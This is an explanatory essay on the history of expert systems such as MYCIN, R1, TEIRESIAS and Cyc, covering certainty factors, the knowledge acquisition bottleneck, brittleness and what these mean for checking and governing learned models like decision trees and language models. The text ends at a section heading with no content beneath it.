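# What the expert systems era teaches about verifying and governing learned rule systems

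## What was an expert system, and how does a learned model differ from one?

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying written rules taken from human experts. In the 1970s and 1980s, such programs advised physicians on infections, planned the assembly of computers and diagnosed faults in machinery. Most artificial intelligence (AI) now in use is instead produced by a training procedure that fits a great many numbers to examples, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished system follows. Engineers spent most of two decades learning to check, test and govern systems whose rules they could read. Only some of what they learned applies to systems whose rules nobody can read, and identifying which parts do requires a fairly exact understanding of how both kinds of system work.

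### Rules and the program that applies them

The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise on infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team's account of the project's origins, describes two main parts. The rule base holds the if-then rules, and the inference engine is the program that selects rules and applies them to the facts of a case. A knowledge engineer questions the experts and writes their knowledge down as rules, which turned out to be the slow step. Because the engine is separate from the rules, it can work in another field with a different rule base. The Stanford team later reused MYCIN's engine this way under the name EMYCIN.

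Engines link rules in two directions. Suppose a rule base contains "if A then B" and "if B then C". Forward chaining starts from the facts. Given A, the engine records B, and given B, it records C. Backward chaining starts from a goal, such as finding out whether C holds. The engine looks for a rule that concludes C, finds that this rule depends on B, and looks for a rule that concludes B. University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces MYCIN's backward chaining to a few lines of code. If the goal is already a known fact, the procedure succeeds. If some rule concludes the goal, the procedure runs again on each of that rule's conditions. Otherwise, the program asks the user. Both methods reach C from A, but a backward-chaining program asks only for facts that its current goal depends on.

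### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN's task was to work out which bacteria were probably making a patient ill and which antibiotics to give. It had 200 rules in 1975, according to Shortliffe in *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978. A typical one is RULE036, which van Melle prints in code and in English in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. The rule, in paraphrase, is that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

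Every session began from one goal rule, whose first condition was that some organism in the patient required therapy. Van Melle reproduces part of a session in which the engine works backward from that condition. A blood culture had grown a gram-positive organism. RULE090 concludes that an organism requires therapy if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is associated with significant disease. The engine had not yet established the last condition, so it retrieved RULE032, which concludes that an organism from a normally sterile source is associated with significant disease (0.9) if it is not a contaminant. Blood is normally sterile, so the engine still had to determine whether the organism was a contaminant. It used RULE039, which finds weak evidence (0.4) of a contaminant if the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-positive and the laboratory added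 penicillinase (an enzyme that breaks down penicillin). The engine had the first two facts but not the third, so it displayed question 34, which asked whether anyone had added penicillinase to the culture.

The physician could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed RULE039, marking the conditions it had already established. A second WHY brought up RULE032, and a third brought up RULE090. Answering "yes" to the original question would have let RULE039 add its weight to the hypothesis of contamination, which counted against treatment, while "no" would have ruled out RULE039 and left only any other rules about contaminants to apply.

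The strengths in these rules are certainty factors, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that experts assigned by judgement. To apply a rule, the engine takes the certainty of the weakest condition as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. In Shortliffe's example, an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, a rod with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6. The rule, which places such organisms in the family Enterobacteriaceae, has a factor of 0.8, so the conclusion should get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The engine treats a condition at 0.2 or below as false, a threshold the team chose by trial.

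When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the engine combines them as X + Y(1 − X). If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, the first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty and the second closes half of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Applying the rules in the opposite order also gives 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9, and more supporting rules could bring it closer to 1 but never past it.

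Heckerman (2016) shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these numbers, called certainty factors, measure changes in belief, although they look like probabilities. He also shows that the formula for combining them implicitly treats the pieces of evidence as independent of one another, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Real evidence often fails this condition. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl are strong evidence if three reporters found out separately, but much weaker if all three copied one source. The formula combines three reports worth 0.5 each into 0.875 in both cases.

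Another of Heckerman's examples matters more for checking a rule base one rule at a time. A householder's rule base contains the rule "if the alarm sounded, there was a burglary" (0.99). The householder then adds two rules, that a radio report of an earthquake means there was an earthquake and that an earthquake sets off the alarm. Now a report of an earthquake raises the system's belief in a burglary, when it should lower it because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary gives the wrong result when nobody has reported an alarm. Each of these rules seems sensible on its own. Heckerman attributes the problem to modularity, because an uncertain rule, unlike a logical one, can stop being valid when other facts are known.

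### R1, which worked forwards

John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote R1, later known as XCON, for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX-11/780 computer in so many variants that it took an expert to turn a customer's order into a working machine. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the company had tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed. R1 took in an order, added any missing parts, and produced diagrams that showed the technician where everything went. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that the system had 772 rules and a separate database of about 420 components, each with about eight properties.

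R1 chained forwards. A working memory held the facts of the order and the partly planned machine, and the engine repeated what McDermott calls the recognize-act cycle. In each cycle, it found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of working memory, chose one and carried it out. Carrying out a rule changed the memory, which changed the set of matching rules. One rule assigned a single-port disk drive to a data channel if no dual-port drives were still waiting, the channel had room and already served at least one disk drive, and the cable type was known. Other rules only started the next stage of the work. The six stages ran from checking the order for gross errors to laying out the cables. R1 seldom had to undo a decision, although fitting circuit boards into their boxes sometimes took several attempts.

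When several rules matched at once, the engine chose a rule that used all the information another rule used, and more, on the assumption that it dealt with a special case. This made exceptions easy to add, but it also meant that a new rule could take over cases from an older rule even though the older rule was unchanged. In R1, as in the burglar alarm, what a rule does depends partly on the other rules.

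### From DENDRAL to the boom

The work that led to MYCIN began with DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of unknown organic molecules from laboratory data. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods of problem solving. Feigenbaum took the idea of if-then rules from Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon, and the team recoded much of DENDRAL's chemistry as such rules. MYCIN followed in the early 1970s. At Carnegie-Mellon, McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a programming language for rule systems, and by 1980 DEC's manufacturing arm was using it regularly. In 1985 Newell called expert systems "the major advance in the field during the last decade", as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI)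 history*. By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Expert systems attracted heavy investment, much of it from governments, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the boom's collapse to the late 1980s. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares that cycle with the present boom in language models.

### How a neural network comes by its behaviour

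The builders of expert systems had rivals throughout. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the "symbolists", who wrote knowledge down, with the "connectionists", whose approach led to today's neural networks. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. For each example, training runs the example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

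A network with a single unit is enough to show what this involves. Its inputs are the three findings in RULE036, each coded as 1 when present, with starting weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 and a constant term of 0. For a gram-negative anaerobic rod, the weighted sum is 0.2, which the usual S-shaped curve turns into 0.55, little better than even odds for *Bacteroides*. If the laboratory then confirms *Bacteroides*, the correct output was 1 and the error is 0.45. With a step size of 0.5, the standard update adds 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23, to each weight and to the constant, and the unit now gives 0.75 on the same findings. Training on thousands more cases, including many with other organisms, would raise and lower the weights until the outputs fitted the records as a whole.

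By then the unit might behave much as RULE036 does, but neither a person nor any part of the program ever wrote down a condition and a conclusion. The unit has acquired an implicit rule, a regularity that a model follows but that is not stored anywhere as a readable statement. With three weights, a patient reader could still work out the rule from the numbers. Today's large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, have billions of weights in many layers, and any one weight contributes to a vast range of unrelated outputs. Researchers now try to recover recognisable patterns, known as features, from the activity inside such networks.

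Most current systems model the statistics of large datasets, according to a columnist in Communications of the ACM. MYCIN also drew on probability and statistics, but its numbers were written into rules that a physician could look up. Its certainty factors borrowed informally from probability theory, and the figures in its drug rules came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, which had recorded how often each organism proved sensitive to each drug. Another hospital could have substituted its own figures. The columnist's claim that the approaches dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability is therefore slightly too strong for MYCIN.

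### Learned rules that people can read

A model learned from data can still be readable. A program that builds decision trees starts with a table of past cases and picks the question that best separates the outcomes, such as whether the organism is gram-negative. It divides the cases by their answers and repeats the process on each group until the groups are nearly uniform or too small to divide. The result is a flow chart in which each path from top to bottom amounts to an if-then rule. An expert can read the chart and object to it, even though no expert wrote it. The Stanford group's own Meta-DENDRAL, a sister project to MYCIN, derived readable rules of chemistry from laboratory data.

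The term "learned rule system" covers both trees and networks, and a tree sits between a network and an expert system. A physician could have given some reason for RULE036, whereas a branch in a tree is there only because it separated the training cases well. A tree with ten thousand branches is also too large for anyone to take in, and practitioners often combine the votes of hundreds of trees.

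| | Expert system | Decision tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the knowledge sits | In a list of rules, apart from the engine | In the questions and branches | Spread across the weights |
| Who put it there | Experts and knowledge engineers, rule by rule | A training program, from cases that people selected | A training program, from examples that people collected |
| How people change it | They edit, add or delete a rule | They retrain it, or cut a branch by hand | They train it further, usually on new examples |
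| What a reader sees | Every rule, in words | Every path, in words, if the tree is small | Numbers |

Adding a rule to MYCIN was mechanically simple. The system added the rule's name to the list of rules bearing on its conclusion, and the engine could then use it without anyone specifying how it related to the other rules. Van Melle writes that engineers could add, delete or modify single rules "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system", though the burglar alarm example suggests that smaller effects were possible. A neural network has no comparable list. Further training typically changes many weights at once, so a correction aimed at one mistake may alter answers to unrelated questions, and people find out which ones by testing.

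Unusually, MYCIN generated the English text of its rules from the code that its engine ran, by filling in a phrase attached to each function. The rule on the screen could therefore hardly differ from the rule in operation. This is a strong form of inspectability, because a person can read what determines the system's output and check it. An explanation of a neural network's output is separate from the network's computation, so somebody has to establish that the two match.

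### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated specification or formal properties, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's description of verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". If two MYCIN rules drew contradictory conclusions from identical findings, verification could detect the contradiction without requiring any medical knowledge. A rule recommending a drug that had stopped working against *Pseudomonas* might pass every such check, and exposing it would require validation against real cases or specialists' judgement.

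Expert systems fit this scheme poorly because their specifications were rarely complete. Preece describes a program that plans how to load vehicles. Its developers can state firmly that it must never produce a load unbalanced enough to endanger the operators. They may also want 90% of its plans to come within 15% of the optimum, but find that nobody can define the optimum. The ban on dangerous loads is a minimum competency requirement, a statement of what a system must always or never do, even where ideal performance cannot be specified.

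In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe also distinguish checking that the rule base is correct from checking that the program applies it correctly. In an expert system, people can examine both, because the rule base is text and the program is ordinary software. The program that runs a neural network is also ordinary software, mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can verify it to a high standard. Verifying it gives them almost no evidence about whether the model will recommend the right drug, because the same program runs both good and bad weights.

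## Why was expert knowledge so hard to turn into rules?

The Stanford group learned from DENDRAL, years before MYCIN, that a chemist's judgement was much harder to put into a program than chemical facts were. *Knowledge Engineering*, the group's account of how it built its rule bases, reports that the earliest version of DENDRAL kept the atomic weight of carbon inside a program function, which a programmer had to change whenever a chemist needed a new element. The group soon moved such facts into tables, where they were trivial to add.

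Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called acquiring expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems, and the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became standard. He wrote that much of what experts rely on is good guesses and good practice learned on the job, which they are willing to share but cannot, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum still thought that a patient outsider could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert.

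His main example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. It used 55 rules that were not in any medical textbook. The engineers drew them out of one physiologist using 100 cases, then tested the program on 150 others. Its diagnoses matched the expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of those, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. On average, each rule took less than an hour of expert time but as much as 15 hours of engineering. PUFF was a favourable case, since the engineers reused MYCIN's inference engine and most of the input came from a measuring instrument.

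### From the clinic to the code

Suwa and colleagues describe how knowledge changes on its way into a program. A rule from their own system, ONCOCIN, illustrates what could go wrong. ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. The rule, Rule 75, sets the dose when chemotherapy resumes after an aborted cycle.

The knowledge starts as experience of how patients cope with treatment. That experience may be incomplete, inconsistent or partly wrong, and even a perfect transcription would preserve those flaws. The expert then has to put it into words. An oncologist might say "go back in gently if the counts are all right", and another oncologist would understand, but the knowledge engineer who is listening knows far less medicine. *Knowledge Engineering* warns that the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too crude for solving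 hard problems.

The engineer then needs a rule with definite conditions. Rule 75 applies to every drug in the drug combinations MOPP and PAVE. If this is the first cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts do not warrant a reduced dose, the new dose is 75% of the previous dose. The rule replaces "gently" with 75% and "all right" with a yes-or-no question. If the engineer has misunderstood the physician, neither may notice until the program gives bad advice.

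To test the condition about blood counts, the code checks whether a parameter named NORMALCOUNTS has the value YES. A count can presumably be somewhat below normal without warranting a smaller dose, so a later programmer who relies on the name could misread the rule. Coding a rule can also introduce spelling and syntax errors, as well as errors of scope, because the code lists the treatments to which each rule applies. When Suwa and colleagues found conflicting or redundant rules in ONCOCIN, the cause was generally a rule with the wrong treatment attached.

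MYCIN's rules also had certainty factors, which undermined two of the team's assumptions. The team had expected experts to write new rules without looking at the old ones, but some experts needed the old rules to decide whether a piece of evidence deserved 0.4 or 0.7, because they had to compare it with other evidence for the same conclusion. The team had also expected experts to be able to ignore the inference engine, but an expert sometimes had to know how the engine would use a rule to write it properly.

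The expert and the engineer worked in a loop. The expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases, the two discussed anything that had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until the program failed again. The team built a library of test cases that ran overnight and recorded every change in the program's advice. Even so, the team considered the slowness of this loop one of the main problems in building an expert system.

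### Tracing a wrong answer with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to let the expert do most of this without the engineer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes the resulting program, TEIRESIAS, which worked on MYCIN's rule base. Its premise was that experts find it nearly impossible to answer "What should I know about the patient?" They find it much easier to say what knowledge would have prevented a mistake when they have just seen the program make it, along with the facts and rules behind it.

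In Davis's worked example, MYCIN has attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, RULE184, which weakly supports *Pseudomonas* (0.3) when the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen and its family is unknown. The expert approves the rule but says MYCIN should have worked out the family, Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have identified the family and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert answers that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing, so TEIRESIAS prompts the expert to type it in.

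The expert types two conditions in English, one about the type of infection and one about the site of the culture. TEIRESIAS works mainly from keywords and turns them into four, including one the expert never mentioned, that the patient caught the infection in hospital. Because the program translates its code back into English for approval, the expert sees the error and corrects it. TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with a statistical summary of similar rules already in the rule base. Those rules usually include where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposes a third condition, that the organism entered through the gut, and the expert accepts. When MYCIN runs the case again, all three errors are gone. RULE184 no longer applies, and another rule that depends on the family now adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

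The example is tidier than real debugging because Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule. He thought the method suited the later stages of building a rule base, when only one or two rules may be missing. TEIRESIAS took "the gut" in the proposed third condition from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the rule would work for this patient but not that it was right for others. The program also judged new rules by their resemblance to old ones, so Davis warned that errors in the existing rule base could send it "stubbornly down the wrong path".

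According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the specialists working on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, but the team still considered it a success and built much of it into EMYCIN. TEIRESIAS had one small feature worth keeping, which required a reason for every new rule and stored that reason with the author's name, the date and the case. The team included this feature because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules that no longer seemed to make sense.

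### Poor tools or unstatable knowledge?

TEIRESIAS reflects one explanation of the bottleneck, that experts had the knowledge but the methods for extracting it were slow. On this view, better editors, better questions and better-trained engineers would solve the problem, and PUFF's 50 hours look like encouraging evidence.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that expert knowledge was hard to turn into rules because people follow explicit rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a stated speed, whereas an experienced driver responds to the whole situation, much as in similar situations before, without consulting any rule. If the engineer building a program insists on rules, the expert gives the ones that beginners learn, and the program performs like a competent beginner.

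I think this argument proves less about expert systems than it may seem to.

A rule base only has to give answers about as good as an expert's, which PUFF's rules mostly did, and it can do so without reproducing the expert's thinking. The Dreyfuses' argument is stronger where the expert's skill lies in perceiving the situation, because rules can be applied only after someone has described that situation.

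The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same problem among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed all had personal contact with people who had already built one. Some of the knowledge they gained this way was easy to state, such as how short one electrical lead had to be, but at first nobody had realised that the length mattered.

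Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: knowledge that people could state but have not, bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, and understanding that comes only from living in a society. This distinction somewhat reduces the disagreement. TEIRESIAS was good at finding the first kind, as in the laser-lead example, because a failure on a real case shows that something is missing. It offered little help with the other two, and Davis excluded tasks such as recognising speech or scenes, where low-level signal processing matters a great deal.

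### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing the people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that they systematically left things out when they described their own jobs. They counted writing programs as work but tended not to count meetings, email and keeping the laboratory running, although these filled much of the day.

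They carried the same habit into their study of experts. A companion article, *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), describes engineers who treated knowledge as explicit, orderly and contained in one person's head, so that they could extract it by interview. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they missed what the expert did without thinking to mention it, including what came from colleagues and surroundings. Finished systems tended to fail suddenly on real-world cases, or "fall off the knowledge cliff", as the builders put it. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe connects it with what the engineers had missed.

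Her account complicates the argument about tacit knowledge, because some of what the engineers missed was in plain view. Forsythe and Buchanan (1992) add in *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering* that technically trained staff may find nontechnical problems harder to recognise than technical ones. Buchanan had helped to lead both DENDRAL and MYCIN, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

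Roy objects in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. Any formal language for knowledge commits its users to certain kinds of objects and ways of reasoning, and so biases what they can record. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer who had watched a ward for a month would still have had to fit their observations into if-then rules.

### Learning the rules from examples

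If experts can classify cases more easily than they can explain them, a program might do better to learn from the cases. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois tested this in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980). They built two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program named AQ11 derived the other from 290 diagnosed plants, each described by 35 properties such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

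AQ11 starts from one plant with a given disease and searches for general descriptions that fit it but fit no plant with a different disease. It keeps the best description, sets aside the plants that description covers, and repeats until its descriptions cover every plant with that disease. On 340 other plants, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules.

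The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the program in one respect. Its training and test plants came from the same collection, while the pathologist's rules had to summarise a career's experience. AQ11 also depended on human expertise, because people had chosen the 35 properties and diagnosed the plants it learned from.

The Stanford group had similar success with Meta-DENDRAL. Feigenbaum reports that its learned rules rivalled those of the group's chemists, and that it found rules for several families of molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Learning could therefore produce knowledge that interviews could not, because no expert had it yet.

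Ross Quinlan's ID3, developed from the late 1970s, made decision trees a practical way to learn rules. It scores how well a question separates the cases by how much the answers reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a group in which a fraction *p* of cases are positive, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all the cases are in the same class.

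Quinlan's standard illustration has 14 mornings, 9 suitable for some outdoor activity and 5 unsuitable, with an entropy of 0.94 bits. Splitting them by outlook gives 5 sunny mornings (2 suitable), 4 overcast (all suitable) and 5 rainy (3 suitable). The sunny and rainy groups each have an entropy of 0.97 and the overcast group has 0, so the weighted average is (10/14) × 0.97, or 0.69. Splitting by outlook therefore removes about 0.25 bits of uncertainty, while splitting by wind removes only 0.05, so ID3 uses outlook first. It then splits the sunny mornings by humidity and the rainy ones by wind, after which the mornings in each group are all suitable or all unsuitable.

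Quinlan's early experiments used chess endgames, where a computer could label every position correctly with almost no effort. He found that nearly all the human effort went into devising properties of a position that could separate wins from losses. Some of the resulting trees were accurate but made no sense to chess players. Davis also pointed out that in many fields nobody had yet collected the cases. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, therefore had people write down common sense by hand.

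### Where the bottleneck went

Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed neural networks because a programmer no longer needed a theory of a skill, only an algorithm by which the computer could acquire it. Large language models have largely borne this out, since they learned grammar without anyone interviewing grammarians. They still depend on human judgement, but people now exercise it when they choose the data, label examples and decide what the model should do.

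A model trained on text learns from what people have written down, so the choice of data matters. No textbook contained PUFF's 55 rules, so a model trained only on the medical books of 1977 would have had to infer them from indirect evidence. Developers can fill such gaps with case records, recordings or demonstrations by specialists, but only if someone knows the gaps exist.

Labelling, like building an expert system, relies on people who cannot fully explain their judgements. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank the model's outputs. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The training procedure turned their rankings into a numerical measure of quality without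 requiring anyone to state a rule. This avoids the difficulty of putting judgements into words, but the model also learns from the contractors' disagreements, and there is no list of rules to inspect for their effects.

OpenAI also had to decide what instructions to give the contractors. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Preece had described a similar problem in expert systems, where users could not say what they wanted and experts could not say what they knew. Learning from examples helps more with the experts' problem than with the users', and developers now write model specifications, documents that state how a model should behave, partly to address the difficulty that remains.

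Language models can also do some of the knowledge engineer's work. Janatian and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to Structure*, had GPT-4 turn legislation into the structured question paths that a legal expert system uses. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of its paths as equal to or better than those written by people. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they would probably do better. However, legislation is an easy source in one respect, because its drafters have already tried to state the rules.

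At a larger scale, writing a statement now costs almost nothing. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu and colleagues (2025) extracted a knowledge base of 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000, or about a hundredth of a cent per statement. These are mostly simple facts, not if-then rules, but they would need the same checking. If only 1% were wrong, the knowledge base would contain a million errors. A person spending one minute on each statement would need more than 800 working years to read them all.

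## Why did expert systems fail outside their narrow range?

PUFF interpreted breathing tests, R1 configured one manufacturer's computers and MYCIN advised on a few kinds of infection. Each did well on the cases its builders had in mind, but outside that range it could give useless or dangerous advice that looked just like its good advice. Such a system is brittle, meaning it fails abruptly and without warning when a case falls outside what people built or trained it for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) applied the term to programs that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually don't recognize their own limitations". He blamed both problems on a lack of common sense.

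### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy writes that if a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. Cholera causes diarrhoea so severe that dehydration can kill within a day, so the urgent treatment is to replace lost fluid.

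The simplest explanation is a missing rule. Adding "if the organism is *Vibrio cholerae*, replace lost fluids at once" would have fixed this case. But the next disease with an urgent complication would have needed another rule, and somebody would have had to think of it in advance, which was not always possible. MYCIN's rules did not cover Legionnaires' disease, for example, because doctors came to understand it only after the Stanford team had finished the system.

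Because MYCIN's rules could not refer to death, it could not conclude that a two-week treatment is no use to a cholera patient who may die tomorrow. A physician would see this even without having read a rule about cholera. According to McCarthy, the rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to doctors, hospitals or illness. MYCIN asked many questions about the patient, but none of its variables stood for a patient, so it could not compare one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy thought this would make it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

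MYCIN also could not recognise that the case was out of range. Its builders had designed it for meningitis and infections of the blood, so a check that compared "intestines" with that short list could have rejected the case without any knowledge of cholera. When a user typed the name of a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". But it accepted familiar words in an unfamiliar situation, which is more dangerous because the physician gets an ordinary-looking answer.

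McCarthy did not think the example made MYCIN useless, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. The specialists he consulted disagreed about selling MYCIN to doctors for their microcomputers. Some would have accepted it if someone kept the rules up to date, while others objected that it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group had partly picked up programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

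*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about the Cyc project, also separates these causes. It says that expert systems don't understand the extent of their knowledge, but that their brittleness comes mainly from a lack of common sense. A program full of rules about skin diseases, for instance, has no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. The cholera case suggests that which cause matters more depends on the aim. A check on the site of infection would have been the easiest way to make MYCIN safer, but only more knowledge could have helped it treat the patient.

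### Common sense by hand

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's complaint and proposed to supply the missing knowledge. They argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialised knowledge runs out. This includes both what encyclopaedias contain and what they assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies from unrelated fields. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy force and try to contain it.

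They expected the same store of knowledge to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Engineers often entered a new rule by copying a similar one and editing it, and the more a system contained, the more likely they were to find a close match. Lenat estimated that coding the knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. After that, Cyc was supposed to know enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat (1995) recalls that this stage was due to begin in the mid-1990s, and that he and Shepherd started out "knowing we had little chance of success".

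Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for things the writer had left unsaid. A reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" knows that the wet head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. The staff generalised each fact as far as they could, here to "animals have heads", before writing it in formal logic. Nearly all these statements are defaults that allow exceptions. When a new statement contradicted an old one, the staff usually assigned the two to different contexts. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and answer that there are none in the real world.

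To answer a question, Cyc chains such statements together. Suppose someone watches their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether the parent is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is a child of her parent, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the parent is not smiling, derives a contradiction within about half a dozen steps, and concludes that the parent is smiling. These steps also serve as its explanation. Because each rule is only usually true, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

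Reasoning of this kind is very slow when the logic is rich enough to express whatever people can say. Cyc's developers wrote special-purpose reasoning programs to speed it up, about 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They turned off their general theorem prover, meant as a last resort, after it failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row. When a new application ran too slowly, they showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how the experts avoided so many steps, and often wrote another special-purpose program. New applications could therefore require interviews with experts even after Cyc had tens of millions of general statements.

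Cyc's developers put in the 2,000 person-years, but Cyc never reached the stage at which it would educate itself. Haigh suggests that this was partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls the project a failure after 40 years and 30 million rules and finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence. Liu puts the cost at $200 million, while Haigh reports that the consortium alone provided more than $500 million. The project passed to a private company in the mid-1990s, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that its closed nature may explain why other researchers showed little interest. Because the project was closed, Cyc's abilities were also hard for outsiders to measure.

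Cyc did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors typed requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to justify each selection with a chain of reasoning. Even for this task, the developers first had to add new information to the knowledge base.

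### Rules that adapt

John Holland of the University of Michigan wanted a system that could find and revise its own rules. In 1986, he and his co-authors claimed that such systems could perform and learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*).

In a simple classifier system, a string such as 1011 records four yes-or-no facts about the current situation. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the condition may contain #, which matches either value, so the condition 1#1# matches 1011. Matching rules compete to act, and stronger rules are more likely to win. If an action leads to a reward, the program strengthens the rule responsible and passes some of the credit back to the earlier rules that led to it.

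From time to time, the program also creates new rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It takes two strong rules, cuts their conditions at the same point and swaps the ends. Cutting 1#1# and ##01 in the middle gives 1#01 and ##1#. The new rules replace weak ones, and the rewards show how well they work. Many versions also create a rule when no existing rule matches.

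This addresses brittleness in two ways. General rules with many # symbols still apply when no specific rule does, much as Lenat's general knowledge was meant to. The system can also adjust when conditions change. But it needs a reward signal and learns by making mistakes. If a version of MYCIN had to discover the treatment for cholera this way, patients would die before it succeeded, unless its builders had a realistic simulator.

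Classifier systems remained a specialised field. Genetic algorithms became more popular, and *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes them as one of the hot areas of AI after the expert systems bust. Holland's broader idea of adjusting behaviour according to reward is now standard in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

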